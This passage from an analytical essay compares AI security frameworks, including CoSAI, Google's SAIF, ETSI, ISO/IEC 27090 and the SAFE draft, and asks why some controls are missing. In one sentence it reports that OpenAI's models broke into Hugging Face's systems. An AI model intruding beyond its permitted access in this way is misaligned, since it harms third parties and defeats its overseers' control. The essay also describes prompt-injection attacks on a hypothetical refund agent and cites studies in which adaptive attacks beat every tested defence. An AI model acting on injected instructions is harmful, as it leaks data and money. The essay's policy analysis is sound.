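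A company can also protect its interests by including a control in the framework but assigning the work to someone else. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the coalition's board approved on 26 May, shows how responsibilities can be divided. It splits an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

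CoSAI's main example is a prompt injection that gets past a chatbot's filters and exposes personal data. Suppose the same thing happens to the shop's refund agent, which a software firm built using another company's model on a rented cloud platform.

| Party | What it is accountable for |
|---|---|
| The model's maker | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documentation of its known weaknesses |
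| The cloud platform | Isolation between customers, which limits the damage |
| The software firm | Guardrails, input validation and limits on the data the agent can reach |
| The shop | Classifying its data, deciding what the agent may see, and procedures for incidents |

In this example, the input filter belongs to the software firm, which is reasonable because the firm knows what the agent is supposed to do and can test the filter against that. CoSAI's other tables make it less clear who the filter belongs to.

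One table makes the customer accountable for "User Input", the content of prompts, whether it rents bare computers, builds on a managed platform or buys a finished application. If a thief emails the refund agent, the shop would therefore be accountable for an email it didn't write and may not have been able to screen.

Another table covers "Content Filtering & Moderation", the nearest entry to an input filter, and lists the model's maker as accountable and the user or organisation as responsible. In this kind of table, the responsible party usually does the work and the accountable party answers for the result, so the shop would do the filtering and the model's maker would answer for it. Separately, CoSAI tells whoever runs the model to perform "rigorous input validation". Several layers of filtering make sense, but a shop that has lost money could have trouble working out whose filter failed.

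The four tables that assign components to named parties have 17 entries in total.

| Accountable party | Components |
|---|---|
| User or organisation | 7 |
| Provider of the model or AI service | 5 |
| Application developer | 4 |
| Cloud or platform provider | 1 |
| Provider of the agent platform | 0 |

The user or organisation is also responsible for six components for which someone else is accountable, so it is accountable or responsible for 13 of the 17. The division is less harsh on customers than these totals make it look, because several of the seven components for which they are accountable, such as staff training and rules on acceptable use, concern things that only they can do. It is harder to defend making agent platform providers accountable for none. CoSAI says elsewhere that these providers share accountability with the application developer when agents act with little supervision,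 but this contradicts its own rule of one accountable party.

The division of security work matters because a task may not go to the party that can do it most cheaply. In an invented example, 1,000 shops use the same model and each spends $3,000 a year on filtering, or $3 million in total. If the model's maker could provide the same protection for $1 million, leaving the work to the shops would be wasteful. But the maker has little reason to spend the money if the shops bear the losses. Some protections also depend on local knowledge. Only the shop knows that a particular order cost $149, so the maker can't set that order's refund limit.

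The acknowledgements partly support the view that suppliers shaped the result. The people listed with company affiliations work for firms such as Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Dell, Google, Intel and Meta, which develop AI or supply the equipment and services to run it. CoSAI also tells vendors that clear boundaries can shorten sales and reduce support costs. But the three lead authors list no such affiliation, and several other people give only personal email addresses, so the list doesn't rule out customer influence.

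CoSAI also asks suppliers for a lot of evidence. Its example of the minimum for a model developer includes training data documentation, bias evaluations, red-team results and a list of software components. Suppliers would have more work if shops put these demands into their contracts.

SAIF assigns 15 of its 24 controls to both makers and deployers, six to deployers alone and three to makers alone. One of the six deployer controls requires deployers to inform users about the risks of AI, but no control requires the model's maker to inform the deployer. ETSI does require developers to tell operators about security threats the developers can't resolve. Google already does part of this by publishing documentation for its own models, but SAIF doesn't require other makers to do the same.

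Formal standards can burden customers too. ETSI requires end-users, a group that includes consumers, to protect sensitive data such as training data against unauthorised access. Few consumers have training data, so the requirement may just be loosely drafted.

### Duties that would inform outsiders

SAIF's omissions fit the idea that companies avoid duties to disclose. It has a control for managing the response to an incident but none for reporting the incident to anyone. Under SAIF, a firm should make sure it has permission to use its training data but need not disclose where the data came from. SAIF also gives the shop no way to confirm that its supplier applies the model controls.

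Almost any customer would value one missing right. Suppose the shop tests its agent on an expensive model that resists most hidden instructions. A reseller then saves money by sending some of the shop's requests to a cheaper model. The shop's tests no longer apply to the agent that is paying refunds, and the shop may not notice the change.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, call protection against this "service integrity", meaning that customers get the model they paid for and the bill matches their use. They compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations, including OWASP's list, MITRE ATLAS, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. None requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it used (tokens are the units of text that providers bill for).

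This omission favours providers, but companies didn't write all of these texts. The EU and China left the same right out of their rules. Lack of research may be part of the reason, since only seven of the 120 studies in the review concern service integrity. The problem is also technically difficult, because none of the ten cryptographic or hardware methods for protecting customers against their provider works without the provider's cooperation. A customer can compare a service's answers statistically with those of the advertised model, which gives evidence of a substitution but doesn't prove what happened to each request.

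Google offers its cloud customers a limited form of inspection. Access Transparency records when Google's staff access a customer's data for support or operations, and Access Approval lets the customer decide whether to allow that access. Google is evidently willing to reveal some of its own conduct to paying customers, but neither feature is a control in SAIF, and the framework doesn't require every supplier to reveal the same.

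SAFE is the strongest evidence against the disclosure explanation. Companies helped write the draft, which would make members report their own failures, notify customers and publish some findings. ETSI's text, which originated with a government, requires an incident management plan and a public vulnerability disclosure policy, but it requires less disclosure to outsiders about what went wrong.

SAFE is still a voluntary draft and can't grant the legal protection that makes reporting easier in aviation. TinyFish says the aviation system has received more than one million reports partly because reporters are immune from enforcement. A group of companies could promise not to punish one another, but only a law could stop a regulator or an injured customer from acting.

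On liability, CoSAI's framework similarly "does not define consequences for accountability failures" and leaves these to law, contracts and company policy. This protects CoSAI's members from a commitment they might regret. It also reflects CoSAI's lack of power to make one company compensate another.

Courts will decide some cases whether or not a framework addresses liability. CoSAI cites an airline whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian court held the airline responsible and made it pay $812.02. The decision concerned the airline's duty to its customer, so it wouldn't by itself determine whether the refund shop could recover a loss from its model's maker. The shop would need to settle that in its contract, as CoSAI recommends.

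### Writing rules before governments do

Companies may also write voluntary rules hoping that governments will then see less need for laws. SAFE's timing is consistent with this, as the draft appeared on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The Linux Foundation says the proposal doesn't focus on enforcement. The alliance invites new members to "help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators".

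The same facts fit a simpler explanation, which is that companies had just seen a serious incident, wanted to avoid another, and knew regulators would ask for technical advice. An industry group would hardly be more trustworthy if it refused to speak to regulators.

Little in the texts suggests that their authors want to replace the law. SAFE would leave existing legal, contractual and regulatory duties in place. CoSAI says its framework complements the EU AI Act and can accommodate new laws, and it refers readers to the Act for penalties. Authors who hoped to avoid government regulation would have had more reason to argue that voluntary controls were enough.

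A voluntary text can still weaken the case for a law even if nobody states that aim. Better evidence would be a company that opposed a reporting law by pointing to SAFE, or one that supported SAFE only while such a law was likely to pass. Membership and publication dates can't distinguish a wish to avoid regulation from a wish to improve security. Some companies have also supported laws that cover their own work, as Anthropic did in California. For now, avoiding regulation is the least well supported of the commercial explanations.

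### The insiders missing from ISO/IEC 27090

Company interests don't seem to be the only reason for omissions, because a formal standard can have them too. According to ISO27001security, ISO/IEC 27090 largely leaves out attacks by insiders at the organisation that develops or uses the AI system.

For example, an employee at the online shop could change the refund agent's instructions so that it approves every claim from a friend. This doesn't require a hidden instruction from an outsider, so a filter on incoming emails won't help. ETSI comes closer to covering this case. It recommends that developers log changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that guide a model. The shop could then see who changed the instructions and when.

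Google's SAIF also emphasizes insider threats more than the ISO standard apparently does. It calls for minimal internal access to models, weights and data, and for detecting internal as well as external attacks. Google has thousands of employees and valuable models, so it has its own interest in guarding against insiders. A company's experience can lead it to include controls that a committee overlooks.

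The ISO committee may have had a good reason for its choice. ISO/IEC 27090 concerns threats specific to AI, and its abstract says that "established cybersecurity practices remain essential". A dishonest employee with too much access is an old problem that general security standards already cover. This division is reasonable if a firm uses both kinds of standard, but a firm that treats ISO/IEC 27090 as a complete list would miss the insider threat.

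According to ISO27001security, another limit of ISO/IEC 27090 is that it covers attacks that concern an AI system's owner, but not threats from AI that concern its users or third parties. This limit is harder to explain by the existence of older standards. If a criminal used a chatbot to learn a new kind of fraud, for instance, the victims' losses would fall outside the standard. CoSAI's charter similarly excludes the use of AI to write malware or phishing messages.

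Many companies take part in standards committees, and their influence may help explain why the owner's view prevails. The boundary also makes the work manageable, because an organisation can secure a model it controls but has much less control over what a criminal does with someone else's.

### Risks without dependable defences

Some controls are missing or vague because nobody yet knows how to specify ones that work. Prompt injection is the clearest case. Zhou and colleagues describe two studies in which researchers adapted their attacks to the defences. In one, the attacks got past all eight defences against indirect injection, succeeding more than 50% of the time against each. In the other, the attacks got past all 12 defences against jailbreaks and injection, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original tests of those defences had reported attack success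 rates near zero.

These results make it hard to turn SAIF's advice on filtering into a useful requirement. A firm could meet a rule that it must have a filter by installing a bad one, but no filter now available could meet a rule that it must stop every injection. ETSI's requirement that developers and operators ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks" has the same problem. Few systems that use a language model would pass if it were read literally, so an auditor would have to settle for a reasonable level of resistance, which ETSI doesn't define.

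A limit outside the model, such as the shop's cap on refunds, avoids this problem because an auditor can check it with a few test payments. Given the uncertainty about filters, a framework can be excused for describing them vaguely, but it should describe spending limits precisely.

The review also found a gap between the risks that frameworks list and the defences that researchers study. OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and CSA all include attacks that run up a customer's bill. For example, someone could send the refund agent long, complicated emails that make it call the model hundreds of times. None of the 50 defences in the review targets this kind of abuse.

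The shop still has some defences. The review covers published research, so it can miss ordinary commercial measures. Google's guide recommends limits on the size and rate of requests, which would reduce the damage. These limits won't stop an attacker who sends a few requests that each take a lot of computation, and strict ones could block honest customers. A framework that lists the risk still gives readers a useful warning, even if they have only partial defences.

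The evidence for many defences is also weaker than the evidence for attacks. Of the 70 attack and measurement studies in the review, 64.3% included a live commercial service, compared with 30% of the 50 defences. Most defences had worked only on models that the researchers controlled. Authors who know this have good reason to recommend a general approach rather than require a particular product or method.

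Frameworks are also simplified on purpose. CoSAI's risk map groups a model's training with its later adjustment because the risks and safeguards are generally the same. It doesn't show some supply-chain threats separately because they can arise at nearly every stage. Google's original questionnaire was short so that people could finish it in a few minutes. These choices leave things out, but a complete framework that was too long for people to finish would protect fewer systems.

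A control missing from one document may also be in another by the same group. CoSAI published a framework for responding to AI incidents in October 2025, according to its review of its second year, and a guide to signing models the month before. It would be unfair to conclude from the risk map alone that CoSAI's members ignored either subject. But a firm that downloads only the map won't get the controls in the other papers.

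These innocent explanations are more plausible for some of the ten controls than for others. No one could meet a duty to filter inputs perfectly, and a right to verify every request would need technology that providers have not widely adopted. But SAFE's drafters have already written rules for reporting incidents, and ETSI has written recommendations on independent testing and sharing the sources of training data. Google could adapt any of these for SAIF, and CoSAI's members could vote to add them to the risk map. That vote would show whether the companies that make models will support controls that give their customers more information.
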